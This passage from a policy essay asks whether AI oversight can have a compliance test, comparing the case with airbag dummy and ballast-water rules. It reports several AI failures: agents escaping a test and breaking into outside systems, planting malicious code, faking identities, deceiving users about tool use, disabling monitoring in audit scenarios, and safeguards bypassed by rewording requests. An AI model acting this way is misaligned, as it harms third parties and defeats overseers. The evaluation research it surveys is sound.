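Miller also warned that the majority's definition would rule out tests that people judged by eye, such as checking whether a dummy stayed inside the car during a rollover. Peck answered in a footnote that simple observation was acceptable if it left no room for disagreement.

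The judges disagreed less about timing than their language suggests. Both wanted carmakers to have the final specifications well before they had to comply. Miller would have kept the August 1975 deadline while NHTSA finished the dummy, but Peck postponed the deadline until after the dummy was finished.

### How much delay the test caused

The government published a new dummy specification on August 1, 1973, less than eight months after the ruling. The stated purpose of the federal regulation *49 C.F.R. Part 572*, as amended in 1977, is to describe dummies precisely enough that they give "repetitive and correlative results" and reflect how well a car protects people. That purpose covers both the repeatability that Peck demanded and the validity that he left undecided.

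Such a specification needs to be updated over time. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (1996) amended the specification for a later dummy, the Hybrid III. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025) revised the chest jacket of the small-woman dummy, partly to limit variation between jackets from different manufacturers, a problem similar to the one the court found in the chest of the 1972 dummy.

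Miller's approach might have worked in this case. On August 1, 1973, the August 1975 deadline that the court had suspended would still have been two years away, about as long as carmakers needed to prepare for a new model year. But the deadline had already slipped several times before the court ruled:

| Date of change | Deadline for passive protection in the front seats | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
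| July 1969 | January 1972 | First proposal |
| Proposed rule, 1970 | January 1973 | Comments from carmakers and others |
| November 1970 | July 1973 | Carmakers' requests for more time |
| March 1971 | August 1973 | To match the annual model change |
| October 1971 (final in February 1972) | August 1975 | White House pressure and cost to carmakers |
| December 1972 | None | The dummy |

The longest of the early delays was political. On April 27, 1971, President Richard Nixon met Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford, and Iacocca complained about the cost of airbags. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have Transportation Secretary John Volpe stop the airbag rules. Volpe objected, but after negotiations with the carmakers Nixon approved a two-year delay. Albaum was an officer of an auto insurer that supported airbag requirements, and he does not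 claim to be neutral, but his account of the meetings is based on sworn testimony and White House memos from the time, so there is little reason to doubt it.

The October 1971 change let carmakers use seat belts with an "interlock" until 1975. An interlock stops the engine from starting until the people in the front seats have buckled up. In the Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the same judges explained that their earlier ruling had indefinitely postponed every option after August 1973 except the interlock. They also excused the interlock belts from the dummy test. The belts had to meet only an older standard that covered details such as strength, width and colorfastness. NHTSA could still check the belts against that standard, but it had temporarily lost the legal means to check how well they protected the wearer.

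Drivers hated the interlock. Congress abolished the requirement in 1974 and ordered that any future rule requiring something other than seat belts go first to Congress, where the two houses could block it. The ruling may have contributed to this setback by leaving the interlock as the only option. Its effect was probably small, since Ford had promoted the interlock and an Allstate lawyer had complained in May 1972, months before the ruling, that no carmaker planned to make passive protection standard in its 1974 or 1975 cars.

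By 1976 the test dummy was no longer the obstacle to requiring passive protection. General Motors had sold airbags as an option on its luxury cars for three model years, and the Department of Transportation (1976) wrote that both airbags and automatic belts appeared able to meet the injury limits in frontal crashes. Passive protection was still optional, and nearly all manufacturers chose ordinary belts. When Transportation Secretary William Coleman called a public hearing that June, he described a dispute about cost, effectiveness, possible hazards and people's freedom to decide how much safety to pay for.

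The government issued another passive standard in 1977 and later rescinded it. After the courts intervened again, a lasting rule took effect in the 1980s under Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole. It let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, but customers believed airbags were safer, and by the early 1990s airbags helped sell cars. The missing test accounts for only months of a delay that lasted well over a decade. Most of the rest came from carmakers' resistance and from politicians who sympathized with them or feared another interlock.

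### Ballast water and the meaning of "living"

Regulating ships' ballast water posed a harder measurement problem. Ships take on this water for stability and may release it in another port, along with any organisms in it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Standards for Living Organisms in Ships' Ballast Water Discharged in U.S. Waters* (2012) limited the concentration of living organisms in the discharged water and created a process for approving treatment systems.

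The approved test used stains and movement to tell living organisms from dead ones. This was a problem for companies whose systems used ultraviolet light, because the light can leave an organism alive but unable to reproduce. Four of them asked to use the "most probable number" method instead, in which a laboratory dilutes a sample in steps, tries to grow organisms from each dilution and estimates how many could reproduce. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Denies MPN Appeals*, the Coast Guard rejected the requests in December 2015 and the companies' appeals in July 2016.

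The U.S. Coast Guard said its regulations required treatment systems to kill organisms, so a test of whether organisms could reproduce did not measure what the rule required. The agency had considered this distinction when it wrote the rule and had deliberately chosen the words "live" and "dead." In Professional Mariner's *Treatment providers, US Coast Guard spar over ballast water testing*, one critic of the decision said the agency was "really isolated" because the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, accepted tests of whether organisms were viable.

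The Coast Guard also considered its own test reliable and repeatable, and the alternative neither. *The case for using the Most Probable Number (MPN) method* (Cullen and MacIntyre, 2017) disputed this. A company could get the alternative approved by showing that it was equivalent to the official test, but *Quantitative framework for validating two methodologies* (Cullen, 2018) pointed out that scientists had no well-established way to compare the two.

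In 2018, Congress passed a law directing the U.S. Coast Guard to consider tests of whether organisms could reproduce. In *Type-Approval Testing Methods for Ballast Water Management Systems That Render Organisms Nonviable* (2022), the Coast Guard announced that it had not adopted any. It did not have enough data to judge the existing methods and invited outsiders to submit proposals. It wanted to know how often a method gave false results, whether different laboratories could replicate it, and whether organisms that seemed unable to reproduce might later recover.

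This resembled the cooperation Miller had in mind, except that it was voluntary. The 2012 limit remained enforceable throughout because the Coast Guard had an official test, even while scientists disputed that test. But the choice of test favored some technologies over others. A system that permanently sterilized every organism could fail because the organisms were still alive, even though sterilizing them might be enough to stop an invasion.

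### Both opinions applied to an AI law

Suppose a law gives the developers of the largest AI models four years to show that their oversight is "effective" and requires them to develop the test that will prove it. The reasoning in the two airbag opinions is useful here, but the ruling would not determine whether a court upheld this law. It interprets the 1966 Act, and a legislature could leave the words "objective terms" out of an AI law. The carmakers also claimed that Standard 208 was unconstitutionally vague, an objection that could apply to other laws, but the court did not rule on it.

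By Peck's reasoning, this law would fail. Each developer would write its own test, much as each carmaker had to finish designing its own dummy, and nobody could compare the results. The law would still fail if a panel of experts decided whether a developer's oversight was effective, because the decision would depend on their opinions. Peck's footnote about simple observation would allow some checks, such as whether a model deleted a file it had orders to keep, because anyone can see that from a record. The footnote would often not cover whether the model's advice was honest, because people can disagree about that.

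Miller would probably object to the law too, at least as written, because "effective" is not a measurable target. He wanted companies to help build the test, but he also insisted that the target be measurable, as it was in the airbag rule, which had numerical limits from the start.

A legislature could fix this by choosing something to count. For example, inspectors could hide 1,000 forbidden actions in a model's work and require the developer's oversight to catch at least 990. That target is measurable, so it meets Miller's definition. Peck's demand for identical results is harder to satisfy because scores vary by chance. If each catch is independent, a developer whose true success rate is exactly 99% will fail the test about four times in ten, while one with a true rate of 99.5% will fail only one or two times in a hundred. Developers could therefore protect themselves by aiming well above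 99%. Inspectors could reduce the variation by reusing the same hidden actions, although developers might then learn to recognize them.

Even a perfectly repeatable version would leave open the question that Peck did not reach. Oversight that catches actions planted by inspectors may or may not catch a model that misbehaves on its own.

The best way to combine the two opinions is to force work on a test before requiring developers to meet a target. The law could require developers to propose tests by a fixed date, with data on the tests' errors and on whether other laboratories could repeat them. The Coast Guard's 2022 list is a reasonable model for what to ask. A regulator would choose or combine the proposals, publish a complete procedure and only then start the period for meeting a target. It would need its own experts, because a developer has an interest in a test that its product can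 pass. It could penalize a company for submitting nothing, but not the whole industry for failing to discover a valid test.

This proposal answers part of the argument against a mandate. A government can order work on a test that does not yet exist, and the dummy shows that a good specification can follow quickly. But engineers in 1972 already knew what was wrong with the dummy, and General Motors had sent NHTSA suggested corrections. In the ballast water dispute, people disagreed about what the test should count, and Congress's intervention had not produced an accepted alternative by 2022. A law that orders the development of a test for AI oversight is much more likely to work if the remaining problem is specification, as it was with the dummy's neck.

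## Why AI oversight has no accepted compliance test

AI oversight lacks much more than a specification. Developers run many tests on their models, but a skeptic can reasonably argue that none does the job of the Federal Test Procedure, which gives EPA a number that can justify a fine and that roughly predicts a car's emissions on the road.

### Four questions a test might answer

Suppose a developer uses debate to oversee a model that writes software. One worry is that the model will add a backdoor, a secret way into the program. An inspector could ask four different questions:

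| Question | Good answer for the software model | Nearest equivalent for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use the oversight method? | Records show that the debates took place | The car has a catalytic converter |
| Did the overseers judge correctly? | The judges approved only code that was really safe | The carmaker's own instruments gave correct readings |
| Did the trained model behave well when tested? | It added no backdoors in the trial tasks | The car passed the Federal Test Procedure |
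| Will the model behave well in use? | It adds no backdoors for customers | The car runs cleanly on the road |

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A developer can hold every debate it promised and still have judges who pick the wrong side. Even if the judges are always right, the model may learn to write safe code only for the kinds of tasks those judges check. And a model that passes its trials may fail when a customer requests something the trials did not cover.

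For cars, the tailpipe test answers the third question and provides evidence on the fourth. EPA can leave the first two unanswered because it does not need to know how a carmaker cleaned up the exhaust. If an AI regulator could measure behavior as directly, it could let developers choose between debate, critique and any other oversight method.

A regulator that required debate itself would need more evidence, because a model might behave well for reasons unrelated to its oversight. The regulator would have to compare models trained with and without debate, which would still require knowing which ones behaved better. Both kinds of rule therefore depend on measuring behavior, and three things make that harder for an AI model than for a car.

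### People disagree about what counts as aligned

Different people can want different things from the same answer. Suppose a student preparing for a school debate asks a model for the strongest case against a vaccine. One grader might mark a persuasive essay as helpful and another might mark it as misinformation.

More familiar goals have the same problem. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, warns that there is no obvious or value-neutral way to measure a principle such as fairness, and sometimes no technically feasible one. The full study behind it, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), points out that auditors would interpret a rule against discrimination in very different ways. But a rule that named one measure of fairness could miss other kinds of bias.

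Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job that requires a license, and 50 in the first group have one but only 20 in the second do. An algorithm that selects exactly the licensed applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects people from the first group two and a half times as often. To select both groups equally often, it would have to reject licensed applicants or accept unlicensed ones. Accuracy and equal selection are each plausible definitions of fairness, but no algorithm can satisfy both in this case.

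New York City ran into this difficulty when it required employers to audit their hiring algorithms for bias. According to Guha and colleagues, the law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city delayed enforcement twice after many people commented and asked what the audits had to include. The final rule, issued in April 2023, required auditors to calculate an "impact ratio", which compares how often an algorithm selects people from different groups, but people still disagreed about some of the details.

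One objection is that car standards also involved disputed value judgments, yet cars were tested before those disputes were settled. Congress had to decide how much cleaner air was worth, and in 1977 it loosened its target for nitrogen oxides. NHTSA and the carmakers argued over the maximum head injury score for the crash-test dummy representing a small woman.

The usual explanation, that people argued about the limit but agreed on what to measure, fits some cases better than others. It fits exhaust well because everyone knew what a gram of carbon monoxide was, and a laboratory could apply whatever limit Congress chose. It is weaker for crash safety, since the head injury score leaves out rotation. It fails for ballast water, where experts disagreed about which organisms to count and the Coast Guard enforced its own definition anyway.

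The objection is therefore largely correct. A legislature can settle a dispute about values by choosing a definition, as New York did, and it would face little opposition in plain cases such as deleting a file against orders. But a model could meet such a definition and still give dishonest advice. Disagreement makes a compliance test for alignment as a whole unlikely, though it does not by itself rule out narrower ones.

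### Nobody has the answers for the hardest tasks

Even when everyone agrees on a definition, an inspector still has to find out whether a model meets it. Few people would defend a model that hides security flaws in its code, but an inspector has to find those flaws to count them. Developers most need help with oversight when the code is too long or subtle for their own staff to check.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 50 contain a serious flaw. Human graders spot the flaws in 30 of them, so they record a failure rate of 3% when the true rate is 5%. The developer then trains the model until it no longer makes mistakes the graders can spot. The training lowers the true rate to 2%, but the recorded rate falls to zero because the graders miss the flaws in the remaining 20 programs. Nobody can correct the recorded rate without a better way to find flaws.

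EPA's instruments measured the gas in any kind of driving, so the agency could find pollution that its driving schedule missed. No instrument detects a hidden flaw or a misleading argument in the same way.

If inspectors planted flaws themselves, they would know the right answer only for flaws that a person could invent. If they waited for events to reveal flaws, they would learn the truth too late to decide whether to release the model. A bad investment plan takes time to lose money, and a well-hidden backdoor may never be discovered.

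Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a measuring instrument, even in cases simpler than AI oversight. Guha and colleagues cite an experiment in which health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. More training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. But those inspectors were looking for visible conditions, whereas two experts who examine a proof that neither fully understands may agree and both be wrong.

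Developers increasingly automate grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's responses, often with the help of another language model. Automation makes large tests affordable and grading more consistent. Consistent grading makes results more repeatable, but not more valid if the grader misses the same kind of flaw every time.

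### A general-purpose model has no standard driving cycle

Cars have one main use, so EPA could base its test on a trip across Los Angeles. The test left out some kinds of driving but covered most of what people did with their cars. A language model can be used for more varied tasks, such as writing a contract for one user and comforting another after a death in the family.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum argue that this variety rules out a uniform test. They write that regulators normally deal with a fairly stable type of product whose problems have known causes. They contrast an AI-assisted braking system with a foundation model, which developers train broadly so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The braking system could reasonably have to pass the same test as any other brakes, because a laboratory can measure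 the car's stopping distance whether or not software helped to stop it. A foundation model has no single task that a laboratory could measure in the same way.

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares foundation models to a Swiss army knife. It cites a study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models. It also describes a restaurant that uses a model to pass customers' orders to the kitchen. If the model makes a mistake, a customer gets the wrong meal. If the restaurant lets the same model answer questions about ingredients, a mistake could kill someone with an allergy, even though the model has not changed. Guha and colleagues similarly point out that crash tests imitate common types of crash, whereas foundation models are not designed for one particular task.

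A regulator could try to build a driving cycle for AI from a mixture of tasks, but whether a model passed would depend on the mixture. Suppose a model gives dangerously wrong answers to 1 in 10,000 programming requests and 1 in 100 medical questions, and the legal limit is 1 in 500. If the test is 90% programming and 10% medicine, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 900 and the model passes. If the test is half programming and half medicine, the rate is about 1 in 200 and the same model fails.

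EPA also had to choose weights for cold and hot starts, and later found from its Baltimore data that they were wrong. AI developers have more data than EPA, which recorded only a small sample of drivers. They could base a test's mixture of uses on records of millions of conversations, and Coglianese and Crum accept that developers can observe many foreseeable uses. A test built from those records would be much better than an arbitrary one.

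A model's test score would go out of date quickly, because other companies keep building new products on the model and the model keeps changing. Guha and colleagues note that a licensing agency would have to decide which updates were large enough to require a new application. And a hospital whose staff asked only medical questions would learn little from an average score over all uses.

Coglianese and Crum think performance standards might still well work for a foundation model that a company has adapted to one well-defined task, such as checking legal citations. They prefer management-based rules for general use. Their argument is persuasive against one test for every purpose, but a regulator could write separate tests for the most dangerous uses, much as NHTSA has different rules for brakes and air bags.

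### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose a regulator solved all of these problems and had a clear definition of failure, a perfect grader and a random sample of real conversations. Even if the model never failed in that sample, it could still fail a surprising number of times outside it.

Let p be the share of conversations in which the model fails. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is:

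(1 − p)ⁿ

A common way to set an upper bound is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. So n × p is about 3, and the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

Any model with a higher failure rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The table applies the formula to a service that handles a million conversations a day:

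| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The last column gives the most failures that the bound allows, and the true number could be zero. But a regulator would need three million trials without a failure to be 95% confident of no more than one failure a day. If an expert took ten minutes to check each trial, checking them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An automated grader could do it much faster, but it would miss any failure it cannot recognize.

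How much this bound matters depends on the harm. Exhaust limits apply to a car's average emissions over a trip, and one smoky acceleration does little damage. If a regulator only wanted to keep ordinary factual errors below 1%, a few thousand trials would be plenty. The bound is a serious obstacle for failures so harmful that even one a day would be too many, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid.

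### When conditions change

The formula holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose 3,000 clean trials covered every kind of conversation except one, and that kind makes up 1% of real use. The test provides no direct evidence about that 1%, so the model could fail in all of it, which would add 10,000 failures a day to the roughly 1,000 that the bound already allows. Running another million trials of the same kinds would not rule out these failures.

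It is also easy to run trials that aren't independent. A tester might write 30 scenarios and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, these 3,000 trials give no more information than 30, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%.

Small changes to a request can defeat a model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes several cases. Researchers got past models' safety training by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense, and other safeguards failed when people wrote in a language that was uncommon in the training data. Attackers look for such gaps and can share any they find, so a random sample of past conversations may badly underestimate future failures.

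Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment that more closely resembles a company adapting a model for its own product. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer or more empathetic. These versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a regulator relying on those benchmarks would have missed the change. This is stronger evidence than the experiment with rewritten requests, because the errors occurred without users attacking the models.

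Some models can also tell that someone is testing them, which makes the test itself a change of conditions.

### What official bodies said in 2026

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that evaluations before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world, which they call the "evaluation gap." In older industries where failures can be deadly, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but they wrote that computer scientists could not yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system would avoid a specific harmful behavior. They also reported doubts about whether red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, gives reproducible results. The outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and which tools the model can use. Government bodies did not claim in 2026 to have solved these problems.

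Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute helped run the secretariat for that report, although the report does not necessarily represent any government's views. The institute and the European Union's AI Office also belong to the international network that published the guide to automated evaluations in July. The guide covers only one part of AI evaluation, which it calls "a broad and rapidly evolving field". After the network met in December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) described the agreement on good practice for automated evaluations as preliminary.

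NIST has been similarly cautious. It lists among the open questions in AI measurement what current evaluations measure and whether their results carry over to real-world settings. Early in 2026 it released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, though it says such benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. In August it published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments until October 6. According to the American National Standards Institute's announcement, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft helps organizations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That may suit a hospital choosing software, but a regulator could not easily compare developers that had each designed a different test.

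NIST has also begun preparing a general standard for AI testing. Its *Outline* put specific test methods in an appendix because they varied so much and some were not yet mature. NIST plans to submit the finished draft as a proposal to standards organizations, which may change it before adopting anything.

The EU's AI Act depends on two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security practices, so a developer's signature does not certify that its model behaves well.

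No government or standards body appears to have adopted a test that decides whether a model is aligned. Guha and colleagues warn that AI standards may take a long time, and compare them to fingerprint standards. NIST and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and the standard for exchanging electronic fingerprint scans came in 1993. US airports and visa offices did not begin collecting all ten fingerprints from visitors until 2008. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since there was much less demand for fingerprint checks at airports before the attacks of September 11, 2001. But fingerprint researchers could take two prints from the same finger and know for certain that the computer should match them, while AI evaluators often have no known right answer to test against.

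## The reply from proxy metrics

A defender of technology forcing can accept that nobody knows how to measure alignment directly and still want a mandate. Nobody measures car safety directly either. Crash tests use dummies in place of people, yet manufacturers changed their air bags when NHTSA changed those tests. On this view, a rule for AI needs only a useful proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. A regulator could limit how often a model deceives users in a fixed set of trials, without claiming that this number covers everything people mean by alignment.

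According to this reply, no test shows whether a model is aligned, but enforcement doesn't depend on one. NHTSA could defend its head injury limit, which is measured on crash test dummies, because researchers had compared accelerations with fractures in real skulls. An AI proxy would need similar evidence linking it to what models do when customers use them.

### The case for public behavioral metrics

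In 2026 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the AI research organization Transluce, argued that regulation often follows from better measuring tools. In one of his examples, oil and gas sites leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging from space could trace a leak to a particular operator. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the EU requires satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

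Steinhardt expects public metrics to change what AI developers compete over. Developers already care about their rank on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two unnamed models, and quote it when they announce new products. But few good public metrics exist for flattery, deception or encouraging a user's delusions, so a developer gains little by reducing these behaviors. Fuel economy became a selling point once EPA standardized the ratings, and he hopes that behavior scores could become one too.

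He also thinks metrics would make rules enforceable. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, and a California law has similar provisions. As long as developers largely decide how to measure their own models, regulators can't easily compare the results or show that a developer has fallen short. The dynamometer solved this problem for fuel economy by making the measurement repeatable.

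Steinhardt's examples are better evidence for measurement in general than for proxies. A satellite detects methane itself, whereas a deception score depends on somebody's judgment of what was deceptive. Chatbot Arena shows that developers will compete over a public score, but it also shows a risk in his plan, since people may vote for the cleverer model rather than the safer one.

### Automated behavioral audits

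In an automated behavioral audit, one AI model tests another and a third grades the result. A widely used tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. The procedure in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a "seed", a plain-language description of a scenario. In one of them, a hospital administrator asks the model to review a patient's case. The files reveal that the hospital will shut down AI systems that favor expensive treatments, and the model has a way to turn off the monitoring.
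2. An auditor model plays the administrator and invents the contents of the files and the result of each command. If an approach fails, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
3. A judge model picks out relevant quotes from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.
4. Researchers convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and average them over all the seeds.

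Anthropic first tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic found concerning. In a second round with newer models and 181 seeds, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Anthropic's own models came first or tied for first in both rounds, but Anthropic also used competitors' models as judges, which makes simple favoritism less likely.

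Petri's judges are only moderately consistent. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. As a judge, GPT-5 also tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Averaging over hundreds of transcripts removes much of the random variation, but not a bias that all the judges share.

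A legal limit would be hard to set because the average depends on the choice of seeds, just as any overall failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. If a model misbehaves only in the 10 of 181 seeds that let it sabotage its supervisors, adding 181 seeds on unrelated subjects halves its average sabotage score without any change in the model. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms and mainly help to compare models.

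The wording of a seed matters too. When Anthropic rewrote its scenarios so that opportunities for misbehavior came later and stood out less, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some of them missed or ignored the opportunity. In other tests, models sometimes tried to report a fictional company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described the water as safe. Those models may have been responding more to the story's drama than to any wrongdoing.

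If a regulator fixed the seeds, the auditor and the judge, a pass would mean this judge saw little misbehavior in these scenarios. That result would be useful, because a developer whose model disables the monitoring in a simulated hospital should find out why before a real hospital buys it. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that people would see the results as neutral. A regulator could more comfortably adopt a tool that no developer controls. But Anthropic did not build Petri primarily as a benchmark, and it says Petri cannot replace careful human review.

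### Audits of models with planted flaws

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is fine or the audit missed a problem. Researchers can measure how often audits miss problems by planting one and checking whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it. The planted problem provides ground truth, which other audits of behavior usually lack.

Earlier researchers had made only a handful of such models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced 56, all built from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Their 14 hidden behaviors include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behavior appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit it. Half of the models learned their behavior from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000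 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that behaved that way.

The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. It succeeded if a grading model decided that any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each investigation 16 times and compared 13 sets of tools:

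| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the planted behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and a set of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a method that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
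| Chat and many raw texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

Adding Petri's transcripts slightly lowered the overall success rate, but the effect depended on the flaw. With them, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. It found a planted concern about animal welfare less often, in 37 runs rather than 60. Petri's standard seeds mostly involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage and were not meant to cover every kind of flaw.

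A regulator could use planted flaws to check auditors, much as laboratories drop a crash-test dummy's head to check its sensors. It might accept an audit only if the auditor had recently found 90% of a secret set of planted flaws. None of the methods in the table would meet that standard.

The detection rate also affects how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a hidden objective, and an audit finds it 58% of the time without ever accusing a clean model. The audit catches about 12 and misses about 8. Of the 88 models that pass, about 9.5% still have a hidden objective, compared with 20% before the audit. If the audit used only ordinary chat, the figure would be about 14%.

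Even these figures overstate how well an inspector would do with a new commercial model. The investigator had ten guesses and knew that somebody had planted a behavior. An inspector would not know whether there was anything to find, and might make false accusations, which AuditBench's success rates do not measure.

A more serious doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. AuditBench gives some reason to think the difference could be large, because success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the same 14 behaviors. The best method in the table found about 85% of the behaviors planted with documents. Models with those behaviors made up half the total, so the method's rate for behaviors planted with demonstrations must have been only about 31%. A regulator that tested auditors only on the easier half would badly overestimate how well they find flaws.

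Unlike the flaws in either half, natural flaws arise by accident during a long training process, and the developer may not have a name for them. The models in AuditBench also had instructions to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, which a model with a natural flaw would not need. No published study appears to have compared detection rates for planted and natural flaws. Such a study could start with the natural flaws that developers have discovered, but that sample would be biased because it would leave out the best-hidden ones.

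Planted flaws can be useful in a rule even if they differ from real ones. An auditor that cannot find planted flaws has given no reason to trust its clean reports. Finding them is weaker evidence that an auditor is reliable, but a regulator could strengthen that evidence by varying how it plants the flaws.

### Incidents in real use

Counting incidents avoids the question of whether a simulation resembles reality, because the misbehavior has already happened. For common problems, a developer can sample real conversations and have another model label each one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The study tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools.

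One category was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this 35.2 times per 100,000 samples. A rule could set a limit in those units, as the EPA does with grams per mile. But the sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding product Codex, and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models.

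Serious incidents are rarer and harder to count. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to complete their assignment. A regulator could count this as one incident or as hundreds. Under a rule about products on sale, it might not count at all because OpenAI was running a test, even though the agents broke into another company's systems.

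A count also depends on someone noticing and reporting an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, relaying Live Science, says an OpenAI agent researching health spending logged into an Australian government portal in June and then gained access to three more government systems. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

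Suppose two developers each have 40 serious incidents a year. One monitors half of its traffic and reports 20, while the other monitors 5% and reports 2. The more careful developer looks ten times worse, and a fine for each reported incident would encourage it to monitor less. This was less of a problem for NHTSA when it counted air bag deaths, because a death in a car crash rarely goes unnoticed. An AI regulator would have to require a minimum level of monitoring and punish concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

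A regulator would also need to know how many chances a model had to misbehave. UA.News reports that in cybersecurity trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions without the researchers' authorization in 10 of 122 runs. In one of the worst cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities. The institute said that it had configured some tasks in a way that made them hard or impossible to complete, so the 8% rate is probably a poor guide to behavior in ordinary office work.

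A low incident count can support a decision to keep a product on the market but not a decision to certify a new one, because incidents happen only after release. EPA has the same problem with cars already on the road and handles it through recalls. An AI developer can withdraw a model much faster than a carmaker can repair 100,000 cars, so incident counts are more useful for AI than the comparison with cars might suggest. However, they are useless for harms so severe that even one incident is unacceptable.

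### Whether scores predict behavior after release

In 2024 there was good reason to doubt that published safety scores measured safety at all. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum on which the models differed most. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

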